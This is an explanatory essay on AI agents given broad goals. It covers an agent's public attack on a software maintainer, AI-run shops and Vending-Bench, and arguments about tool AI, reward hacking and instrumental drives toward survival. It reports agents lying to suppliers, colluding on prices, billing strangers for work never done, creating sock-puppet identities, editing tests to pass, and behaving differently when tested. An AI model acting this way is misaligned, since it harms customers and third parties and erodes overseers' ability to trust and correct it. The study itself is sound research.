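Nobody has publicly confirmed who the operator is, and the description of what they told the agent is their own. The operator couldn't say exactly how some lines had entered the personality file. Since an OpenClaw agent can edit its own instructions, it may have written or sharpened some of those lines itself. Shambaugh thought the agent had most likely produced the attack without being told to. The agent's account had been active day and night for more than two days around the time of the post, which fits an agent working by itself. But a person could still have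 suggested that one post, and people had already posed as agents on Moltbook.

If the operator's account is accurate, the operator didn't request the attack, but it was connected to the instructions. The agent had a job that Shambaugh had obstructed, a blog to write, a combative personality and an operator who preferred not to be consulted. An agent with those instructions could produce the post without any wish of its own to hurt Shambaugh. The evidence of an independent aim would be stronger if the agent had kept attacking him after the operator had given it different work and a milder personality.

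The cause made little practical difference to Shambaugh, because the accusations were public either way, but it matters more for prevention. A rule requiring a person to approve any post about a named individual would probably have stopped this one. It would be much less effective against a system whose goal was to harm someone, because that system could look for another way to do it.

### The five questions for personal agents

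| | An agent keeping travel in order | The agent in the Shambaugh case, by its operator's account |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the work? | The owner once, then emails, events and timers | The operator once, then replies and scheduled reminders |
| How long does it run unchecked? | Until it needs approval or the owner looks | Possibly days, with short replies from the operator |
| What can it change? | The calendar, and bookings after approval | Code proposals, public comments and its own website |
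| How wide is the goal? | One part of a person's life, with no end date | Faults in scientific software anywhere, with no end date |
| Where did the goal come from? | The owner's request, stored preferences and guesswork | The operator's instructions and a personality file that the agent may have edited |

The first answer changes most from delegated office work. A worker who wants a quarterly report asks for each one, but the owner of a personal agent gives permission in advance for tasks that neither the owner nor the agent has identified yet. Einstein, a short-lived coursework agent, offered students something similar, but teachers had already assigned the tasks.

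The goals can also be much broader than writing a report. OpenAI suggests that a dot could help its user build a website for a side business and then keep looking for customers as the business grows. That goal is close to "grow the company's influence", at least if the user never says how many customers are enough.

### Starting work and having an aim

A machine can start work unprompted without having an aim. A thermostat turns on the heating without a fresh request, and computers have run scheduled backups for decades. In OpenClaw, a timer, rather than the model, starts each heartbeat, whether or not there is anything to do.

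Choosing the task is a better candidate. The travel agent planned a trip to a wedding that no timer had specified and nobody had mentioned to it. On Saturday morning it had a goal in the ordinary sense, to find suitable flights. But it had that goal because the manager had asked for help with travel and the agent guessed that this would count. If the manager had replied "I'm not going" and the agent had dropped the matter, that would have shown that the goal was instrumental.

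"Find ways to help" is arguably so broad that almost any behaviour fits it. An agent with an aim of its own could present each step as help, and the owner would have trouble detecting this from a single suggestion. A pattern of behaviour would be more informative. Suppose the travel agent kept asking for access to more accounts, including ones unrelated to travel, even after the manager refused. The agent might still have simply misunderstood the job. To distinguish a misunderstanding from a separate aim, the manager could narrow the assignment to one trip, state that no more access was needed and see whether the requests stopped.

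The OpenClaw agents in the laboratory seldom gave themselves anything to do, even though they had memory, tools, a timer and permission to rewrite their own instructions. This is only weak evidence against hidden goals, since the timers were unreliable and the study didn't test for such goals. But it does show that a model can have the means to start work unprompted without using them to pursue projects of its own.

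## Agents told to run a business or raise money

An instruction to make a profit is much broader than one to keep someone's travel in order, because almost any product, price or customer might help. Since 2025, several organisations have given agents that instruction along with real or simulated money. Their experiments are the clearest trials so far of broad goals that people have set on purpose.

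### The shop in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025 Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. In instructions partly reproduced in *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic told the agent, nicknamed Claudius, that it owned a vending machine, that its task was to make profits by stocking popular products, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

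Claudius decided what to stock and what to charge. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices at the checkout and talk to customers on Slack. It relied on Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, for anything physical. Andon's staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and also posed as the wholesalers without telling Claudius, whose email tool couldn't send real emails. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes the premise as a business run "with no human input", which overstates how much the agent did alone.

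The shop lost money. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, but Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, Claudius bought many metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. For a while it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

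Claudius was easy to talk into discounts. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests.

On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, though no such person existed. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract in person at the Simpsons' home address. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then recorded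 an imaginary meeting in which security told it that someone had altered it to believe it was human, as an April Fool's joke, and it went back to running the shop.

Anthropic doesn't know what triggered this. Claiming to be a person didn't help Claudius sell anything or bring it any other benefit that anyone could identify, so the episode looks more like confusion than a hidden aim.

### Better tools and an AI boss

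A second *Project Vend* report from Anthropic (2025) describes what changed later that year. Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, replaced the original model. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, track customers and orders, and collect payment before ordering. It could browse suppliers' websites but still could not pay them, so a person had to check every purchase.

The shop expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. This led to higher prices and longer waits for customers, but Claudius made more realistic promises.

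Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. On some nights the two agents wrote to each other for hours about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite its chief executive, which shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same underlying model.

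People still had to step in when the agents made bad decisions. Claudius and Cash were ready to agree in advance on a price for January's onions until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It also had no authority to hire anyone.

A trial in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom went worse. The agent started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock. They were trying to break it, so the trial shows how easily determined customers could exploit the agent, not how it would handle ordinary ones.

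Andon Labs had similar trouble elsewhere. By August 2025 it had seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with total sales of more than $14,000. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from staff. One agent ran a "happy hour" in which it agreed to sell a customer $50,000 of shop credit for $1,000 and offered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. It later asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders.

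### A shop with a lease

A larger successor, a boutique called Andon Market, opened on Union Street in San Francisco on 10 April 2026. Its manager is Luna, an agent that runs on Claude models. Andon Labs took a three-year lease, told Luna to turn a profit and gave it a $100,000 budget and a credit card. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said Luna had "full autonomy" apart from signing the lease, but Moneywise reports that staff still approve significant purchases.

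Luna chose the stock, commissioned a mural, interviewed job applicants by phone and hired staff for the shop. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes a shop with many candles, steep prices and no price tags. By September it had few if any customers and was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's summary of a visit.

In August Luna became known for its part in firing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna gave repeated warnings and recommended the dismissal, and people reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to Pandey (2026) in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. The headlines made Luna sound more independent than this. Someone also had to remind Luna of the shop's lateness policy, which it had written and then forgotten, as Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first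 human worker*.

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm with an agent called Mona in charge. In the first week, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. It then suggested cooking them in the oven, but the staff thought they would explode. The baristas displayed Mona's stranger purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*.

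### Vending-Bench, a simulated year

Andon Labs built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which different models can run the same business, because real shops are slow and no two face the same customers. In the original version, some models misread delivery schedules, assumed stock had arrived when it hadn't, or got stuck repeating useless steps. One tried to contact the FBI because the simulation kept charging it a daily fee. The models' reasoning became less reliable over thousands of steps, so running out of room for old messages doesn't fully explain these failures.

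In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version of the test, a model gets $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine in San Francisco. It finds suppliers online, orders by email, moves goods into the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, season, weather and the day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat, others go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The machine costs $2 a day, and a run ends early if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

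The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over several runs. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515. The older Grok 4.3 finished with $35, less than it had started with. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* compares the scores with Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 a year. The best model earned about a quarter of that, although the estimate is a calculation that nobody has tested by playing the full year.

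A newer model doesn't always do better. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th in a vending-machine test, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It recognised the test and recalled details of the research paper about it. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices.

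### From "make a profit" to a false quote

Nobody can carry out "make a profit" directly. An agent has to break it into subgoals, and each of them can be pursued honestly or otherwise:

| Subgoal | An ordinary way to pursue it | A way that conflicts with honesty or the owner's wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Find cheap suppliers | Ask several for quotes | Invent a lower quote from a competitor |
| Set profitable prices | Charge more for drinks that sell out | Agree minimum prices with rival sellers |
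| Keep cash in the bank | Order only what is likely to sell | Refuse refunds that customers are owed |
| Win customers | Answer requests quickly | Give discounts that the owner has forbidden |
| Hire staff | Advertise the job and interview applicants | Hide from applicants that the manager is an AI |

In the simulated events described in the first row, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 for each soda, and the supplier had refused its request for a lower price. Soon afterwards, it told a competing supplier that its current supplier charged $1.00, and the competitor matched that price, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

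Suppose the machine sells 300 sodas a month at $2.50 each and pays the $2 daily fee:

```
at the real price:      300 × (2.50 − 1.35) − 60 = $285
after the false quote:  300 × (2.50 − 1.00) − 60 = $390
```

The lie adds $105 a month to the balance. An honest agent might get the same price by contacting more suppliers, but that takes longer and may fail. Under the instructions, only the final balance counts, so a lie hurts the model's result only if somebody in the simulation finds out and reacts.

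### Lies, refunds and price-fixing

Models often misremember prices. To exclude most honest mistakes, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's written reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. In one clear case, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had been paying by about 0.79 and presented the results to a new supplier as its old supplier's prices. It also claimed to have bought from the old supplier for months, when it had been about three weeks.

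The company also runs an arena version, in which several models operate machines at the same location and can email one another. Across both versions, the models behaved very differently:

| Model | Average balance after a year alone | Conduct that Andon Labs reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
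| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price-fixing in all six of its arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected price-fixing about thirty times |

The highest score came from a model that never lied, so success on the test doesn't require dishonesty. The goal alone can't explain the differences between the five models, because they all had the same one. Training presumably explains them, since it shapes which methods a model treats as acceptable. Opus 5.5 apparently ruled out price-fixing but not inventing a quote.

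An earlier arena game shows how a subgoal can turn agents against each other. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50. Once they agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but matched the price. Sol then complained to the simulated management and asked it to punish Opus 5.

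No real supplier or customer lost money in these runs, and a model that recognises the simulation may treat lying to an invented supplier differently from lying to a person. This is a practical problem for the test, since Fable 5.2 suspected that it was in a simulation. The real shops provide some evidence without this problem. According to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, Luna chose not to tell some job candidates that it was an AI when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them.

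In the office shops of 2025, by contrast, Andon Labs found that practically all of the agents' apparent deception involved inventing something to please a customer. One agent, asked who kept its prices fair, described a pricing team and made up names for its four members. The agents also gave discounts they had been explicitly told not to give. Putting customers' satisfaction ahead of profit made them poor shopkeepers, but training or prompting agents to care more about profit could lead to more dishonesty in pursuit of it, as seen in several of the 2026 models.

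### Any business at all

Other trials let the agent choose what business to run. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, three models each started five real companies. Each company had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a website and the ability to create further agents, but was not allowed human help. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, the rules required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours and banned contacting strangers to make sales.

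| Model | Sales by its five companies | Average loss per company |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

All 15 of the AI-run companies lost money in the 77-hour trial. They were ranked by profit, so Astra, the model that sold nothing, came first. It had concluded that doing nothing would earn the most. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports that Andon Labs attributes this conclusion more to pessimism than to data. Astra was right over 77 hours, because a new business pays for its website and advertising before it has many customers, but the same strategy would be useless over a year. The length of a trial is therefore part of the goal, even if the instruction is only to make a profit.

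Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a harsher version of the experiment. Seven models each got $300 and an unlocked computer, and were told to "make as much money as possible" within 72 hours. Together they sent 2,797 spam emails and earned nothing. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from a public forum and sent them bulk messages. When email providers blocked Qwen 3.8 for sending too much, it switched to a payment service and billed strangers $12,431 for work it had never done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately.

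These agents caused trouble within three days of receiving a vague goal and broad access, even though almost all of them chose to sleep most of the time, one for more than 40 hours in a row. The two experiments used different models and software, so comparing them can't show how much Andon Labs' ban on contacting strangers helped. The ban did forbid the tactic that caused most of the harm in the other experiment.

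### Raising money for charity

The AI Village, a project of the nonprofit Sage, applies the same approach to other goals. In April 2025 it gave four agents a computer each and a group chat, and asked them to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as they could. They raised about $2,000 in a month, mostly for Helen Keller International, which works to prevent blindness and malnutrition. In later runs, agents have organised an event in a park and competed to sell merchandise.

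Members of the public could watch the fundraising and post advice in the chat. Some donors probably gave because they were curious about the experiment, so the total is weak evidence of how much the agents could raise from people who had never heard of it. Raising money for charity also involves many of the same subgoals as running a business, including finding an audience and persuading it to pay, and an agent could exaggerate to a donor as easily as to a supplier.

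### The five questions for agents with a business

| | Project Vend | Andon Market | Vending-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the work? | People once, then customers and the agent's own reminders | Andon Labs once, then the agent, staff and events in the shop | Andon Labs, once per run |
| How long does it run unchecked? | Until a purchase, a physical task or a mistake brings in a person | Until a large purchase or a serious staff decision | One simulated year |
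| What can it change? | Stock, prices and promises to customers | The same, plus hiring, advertising and other people's jobs | Nothing outside the simulation |
| How wide is the goal? | Profit from a small shop, by most legal means | Profit from a boutique over several years | The largest possible balance after a year |
| Where did the goal come from? | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Andon Labs | Andon Labs |

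An agent told to run a business or raise money has a much broader goal than the agents in the earlier cases of delegated work, and it has to decide most of what that goal involves. It is also unusually clear where the goal came from, since people wrote it down, and they can end the run.

Andon Labs looked for power-seeking by agents in the 2025 deployments and found only attempts to expand into new markets and win customers, as a growing business would. No agent refused maintenance or a shutdown. Those models are now old, and staff watched almost every customer interaction, so these findings may not hold for newer agents with less supervision.

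One exchange came closer to testing whether an agent would protect itself. An agent running on GPT-5 claimed to have a tool that filled Amazon shopping carts. An Andon Labs employee said the tool didn't exist and warned that the company might replace the model or shut the system down. The agent offered to stop using the tool but never admitted having invented it. It had told the same story before anyone threatened it, so self-protection may not explain its behavior.

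## Why assistants might give way to systems with broad goals, and why they might not

In the business trials, the broad goals came from people. Some researchers expect people to give agents ever wider goals with fewer checks, and think the training for such work may also produce independent aims. Their argument combines ideas that different writers have put forward since at least 2008, and it has five steps:

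1. Delegation pays, because handing over a whole task saves more time than getting help with each part.
2. Delegation pays more with wider goals and fewer checks, because writing narrow instructions and approving steps both take time.
3. Training on long tasks rewards the persistent pursuit of results.
4. Such training may instil aims that reach beyond the task.
5. Many different aims give a system reason to keep resources and avoid interruption.

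Steps 1 and 2 concern what people want to buy and use. Steps 3 and 4 concern training. Step 5 is a claim about what is useful for achieving most goals.

The claims about demand could be true even if the claims about training are false. Many agents would then be told to grow a company's influence, but none would seek influence without being told to. Step 5 matters in either case, because an assigned goal can also give an agent a reason to keep its budget.

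### The debate over "tool AI"

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then a director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why GiveWell wouldn't recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. One of his objections was that the institute took for granted that a very capable AI would be an agent.

His counterexample was Google Maps. It scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes that route can ignore it. Google Maps has no reason to trick the driver, because it isn't trying to get the driver anywhere. Karnofsky called this kind of program a tool. In outline, it differs from an agent in one line:

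```
tool:    find the action that scores best on some measure
         explain that action and the alternatives to the user

agent:   find the action that scores best on some measure
         carry it out
```

A programmer who can separate calculating an action from taking it can choose whether to build software that does only the first or both. Karnofsky thought that practically all existing software could run as a tool, and that people should therefore expect the same of much more capable AI. Such a tool might help researchers work out how to build a safe agent.

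Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that explaining an action to the user is much harder than it sounds. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence that it predicts will cure cancer, people may be unable to check the prediction and have to trust it. The tool also needs a way to score answers, and a poor one can favour harmful advice. If it scores advice by how happy the user ends up, for example, the highest-scoring advice might be to take drugs.

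Yudkowsky also doubted that tools were the natural default. People notice the software that gives them advice, but much other software acts without anyone approving each step. For example, a computer reallocates memory without a user's approval, and a trading program places orders within microseconds.

*Tools want to become agents* adds that even an obedient tool with no goals of its own might recommend an agent. If a user asks for the best plan that uses the available resources, those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may be one that the AI carries out.

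Events have partly supported both sides. Chatbots became capable across a very wide range of subjects while still answering one request at a time, much as Karnofsky expected. His two versions also remain separable, since a developer can have an agent's software show a person each tool call before running it. But companies turned the same models into agents within a few years, and Claude Code's users approved nearly all of its permission requests. Developers can still build tools, but people may not keep choosing them.

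### Why people might choose wider goals and fewer checks

The writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, expects people to choose agents, much as a driver would rather be driven somewhere than be given good directions. A person who checks an AI's work also limits how fast the whole process can go. Gwern cites Amdahl's law, which describes how speeding up one part of a process helps less as the slower parts take up more of the total time.

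Suppose that choosing a supplier takes ten hours, five for an AI's research and five for a manager's checks:

```
today:                          5.0 + 5.0 = 10.0 hours
AI ten times faster:            0.5 + 5.0 =  5.5 hours
AI ten times faster, no checks: 0.5 + 0.0 =  0.5 hours
```

Dropping the checks would make the job twice as fast today and 11 times as fast with the faster AI, even though the checks take as long as before. A company that keeps the checks might lose business to one that drops them.

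This calculation leaves out mistakes. If one unchecked purchase in 50 went wrong and took 300 hours to sort out, mistakes would take up an average of six hours per purchase. Spending five hours checking each purchase would then save time, as long as the manager caught nearly every mistake. The case for fewer checks therefore depends on how often agents fail and how much damage each failure does, as well as on speed.

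Sometimes human checks cause errors. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the computer's suggestions, and from around 2007 human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong move, increasingly decided games. In work like that, removing the person saves time and improves the result. Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

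Wider goals save time in a similar way. A manager who wants more customers could ask for a market survey, then a list of prospects, then twenty emails, or could just tell an agent to "find us more customers." The agent might also think of something the manager wouldn't have. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, AI companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense.

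### Bounded services and slow adoption

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that very capable AI doesn't need broad goals. It could instead take the form of many separate services, he argues, each with a defined task and limited time and resources. To launch a product, a company could use one service to study the market, another to draft the advertisements and a third to check their claims. None of them would need to aim for the company's success five years later. People would set the larger goals and decide which services to use.

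Gwern's point about speed also applies here, because someone has to coordinate the services. If the services finish in minutes but the person coordinating them takes a day to read the results, the company will be tempted to automate that person's job, which has the broadest goal of all. Drexler claims that people can get the benefits of advanced AI without such an agent, not that they can't build one. Even if he is right, they may not accept the extra work of doing without it.

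The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question how quickly companies will give up control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that organisations adopt powerful technologies only as fast as they can change their procedures, skills and rules. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because they had to reorganise production around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI, and think poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business.

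So far, the evidence is much stronger for the first step than for the second. People are delegating larger tasks to coding agents, especially inside AI companies. But most American businesses still report no recent use of AI, and agents with the widest commercial goals have mostly lost money. Models are improving quickly, so these losses may not last, but they show that a wide goal isn't automatically worth more than a narrow one.

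Slow adoption elsewhere would offer less protection if the danger arose inside an AI company. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on people's ratings, argued in a November 2026 interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*) that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still become impossible for people to control. An AI company could use such a system for its own research without waiting for banks or hospitals to adopt it.

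Competition could push companies to cut corners on control. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports lectures in which Christiano described a "race to the bottom", where developers continue despite known problems because they expect someone else to continue if they stop. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that bad control is bad business is weaker when a company's mistakes mainly harm others rather than the company itself.

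### How long tasks reward persistence

Developers train agents partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a person, another model or an automatic test scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Suppose an agent has to make a program pass a set of tests, but a component is missing. In some attempts it stops and reports the problem, and in others it looks for a substitute or writes the component itself. If only passing the tests earns reward, stopping earns nothing, while the other approaches sometimes succeed. Over thousands of such tasks, training will favour looking for ways around obstacles.

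An agent might get around an obstacle by changing the tests so that a broken program passes. If the grader doesn't notice, training rewards that too. A developer could give credit for an honest report of failure, but the grader would then have to tell whether the agent hit a real obstacle or gave up early. This gets harder as tasks get longer.

*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes an example Christiano gave in his lectures of how far an agent can go. During a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge. When the project's human maintainer got in the way, the agent created a second identity, posing as a user of the project, to help persuade the maintainer that the code was acceptable. This is strong evidence that agents can pursue results persistently and dishonestly, but weaker evidence of an independent aim,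 because the agent was still working on the challenge it had been given.

Developers could avoid this problem if very capable AI didn't need such training. Gwern doubts that they can, because acting also helps a system learn. A system that can choose which data to study, which sources to consult and how long to spend on a problem should learn more efficiently than one that can't. Gwern also gives a short proof that agents are at least as capable as tools. An agent can choose to only answer the question, so it can match any tool and sometimes do better. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, and it doesn't show how large the advantage is. If the advantage were small, people might give it up for safety.

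In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and his colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to account for data. Another would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect how uncertain the theories are. Developers would train the system to estimate what is true, not to achieve results.

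Scientist AI could help with research, where people often need a good explanation or prediction. It could also act as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent sent an email or changed a database, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm, and other software would block the action if the estimate was above a set limit.

As a guardrail, Scientist AI would make agents safer but wouldn't replace them, so the training that rewards persistence would continue. To replace agents, it would have to be useful enough for companies to accept a system that can't carry out tasks itself. Yudkowsky's old objection also applies, because people might be unable to check its most valuable answers. Bengio and colleagues hope to reduce that problem by removing any incentive for the system to mislead people.

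### How an aim could reach beyond the task

Reinforcement learning rewards what a model does, and different aims could lead to the same behaviour in training. A coding agent that always finishes its projects might have learned to do what users want, to get a high score from whatever does the grading, or to collect computing time and access because they helped with nearly every project. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, pointed out at the same lectures that a system can produce answers people like without pursuing the goals they intended.

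Ngo, Chan and Mindermann give a reason to expect some of these aims to be broad. A model trained on many kinds of task benefits most from goals and skills that apply to all of them, and these may carry over to situations or lengths of time that the training never covered. The key-collecting program did this on a tiny scale. A much more capable model might do the same with money or computing power.

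*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* describes an imaginary company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex on a wide variety of tasks and rewards it for behaviour that human evaluators judge to be safe. Alex becomes a creative planner that can pursue open-ended goals over long periods, and it eventually tries to overthrow the people in charge. The scenario assumes Magma makes only a naive effort at safety, so it shows what might happen by default.

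Others are more confident. In *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, argues that AI far more capable than people is "very likely" to pursue the wrong goals. *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by a researcher at OpenAI, goes further and treats it as an established fact that training gives models unintended goals. Christiano is more cautious. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he writes that developers train agents to get as much reward as they can, and that this could motivate the agents to seek power in pursuit of goals that merely correlate with reward. He thinks recent incidents show that this possibility is no longer just theoretical.

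Those incidents include cases in which models broke into outside computer systems during internal security tests. Sam (2026), in *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices*, notes that some people see the break-ins as a sign of careless network security and testing rather than of models slipping out of control. Both could be true, since a company can fail to contain an agent that also shouldn't have tried to get out. But a break-in during a hacking exercise, like the deception on GitHub, may only show that an agent pursued its assignment too far.

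Training could also give systems better aims than the argument suggests. A desirable goal can carry over to situations outside training, as InstructGPT's instruction-following did. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Pachocki still expects that "some agents will be pursuing their own objectives" and warns that alignment may not improve as fast as intelligence.

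### Do models have aims or play roles?

Some researchers doubt that a language model has aims. In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a character, such as a helpful assistant, a pirate or a computer that fears being switched off. A chatbot that begs for its life may therefore have no wish to survive.

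The same idea could explain the posts about freedom on Moltbook, but it also suggests a remedy, which is to train the model to play a decent and reliable character. Some developers already try this, partly by training on text that shows an AI behaving well.

Pachocki thinks this approach can fail when developers then train the model intensively on very difficult tasks. The model may keep producing thoughts that sound well-meaning but learn to use them to justify whatever achieves the goal. For instance, it might reason that reading a colleague's private files is acceptable because the project will help people. Pachocki believes something like this probably happened in recent security incidents involving another company's model.

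Shanahan and colleagues also warn that role play can be dangerous. A model playing a character desperate to survive could do real damage if it can send emails or move money. As in the Shambaugh case, the cause of the damage matters less to the victim than to the developer. The developer might be able to fix a bad role by changing the character, but would have to find and remove an aim that persisted across characters.

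### What good behaviour in tests can show

Narayanan and Kapoor think ordinary testing would catch many bad aims. A company won't let an AI run a power station until the AI has done well at less important work, and a system that badly misread its instructions would fail at that earlier work.

That reasoning works well for clumsy systems, but less well for systems that behave differently when it matters. Christiano said in Toronto that AI systems can notice when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. *Personal Statement on AI Risk* concludes that future tests will reveal almost nothing about how models would act if nobody could stop them.

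If so, good behaviour in tests can't do much to reassure people, nor can it support the case for hidden aims. If models with and without a dangerous aim are about equally likely to pass, a pass barely changes the odds that a model has one, as with the Moltbook posts about freedom. Someone who already expects hidden aims could explain any amount of good behaviour as concealment, so the claim that a model has them needs evidence that could have turned out otherwise. Researchers might get it by examining a model's internal workings, or by observing what it does when it has no sign that anyone is watching.

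### Why many aims favour resources and survival

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that very different goals can lead to similar behaviour. His example was a robot built to play chess. Unless its designers took care to prevent it, the robot would have the same reason as Russell's coffee-fetching machine to resist being switched off. It would also have reason to acquire more computing power, which would help it win.

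The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). He lists several instrumental goals that would help with almost any final goal, including staying in operation, keeping the same final goal, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources. He also argues that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system wouldn't necessarily come to care about what people care about.

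How strong these reasons are depends a great deal on how long the goal lasts. Suppose an agent cares only about finishing its task, and each day there is a 2% chance that someone interrupts it for good:

```
chance of finishing a 1-day task:     0.98       = 98%
chance of finishing a 100-day task:   0.98^100   ≈ 13%
```

Suppose the agent could evade all interruptions, but the effort and the risk of getting caught would leave it with a 95% chance of finishing. Evasion would lower its chances on the one-day task from 98% to 95%, but raise them on the 100-day task from 13% to 95%. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid interruption only on the longer task. This is why a time limit, such as the one in OpenAI's *Model Spec*, can make an agent safer even if its goal stays the same.

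The calculation also depends on the agent caring about nothing except the task. If it cared enough about obeying an instruction to stop, evasion would never be worthwhile. Developers try to train models to accept interruption for this reason, and neither Omohundro's nor Bostrom's argument shows that they can't succeed.

Karnofsky rightly made a more basic objection, that Omohundro's paper assumes an advanced AI will have goals. The argument describes what a system with a goal has reason to do, so it can't show that training will produce such a system. It applies most directly to existing agents and the goals they are assigned.

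A reason to resist also matters little if the system would certainly fail. *Personal Statement on AI Risk* therefore warns that if a model behaves well because it can't get away with anything else, its behaviour could change once it can. Christiano suggests that a capable system wouldn't need to rely on force, because it could recruit human allies and create confusion about whether AI, a technology company or the government was to blame for a crisis.

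### Christiano's forecast

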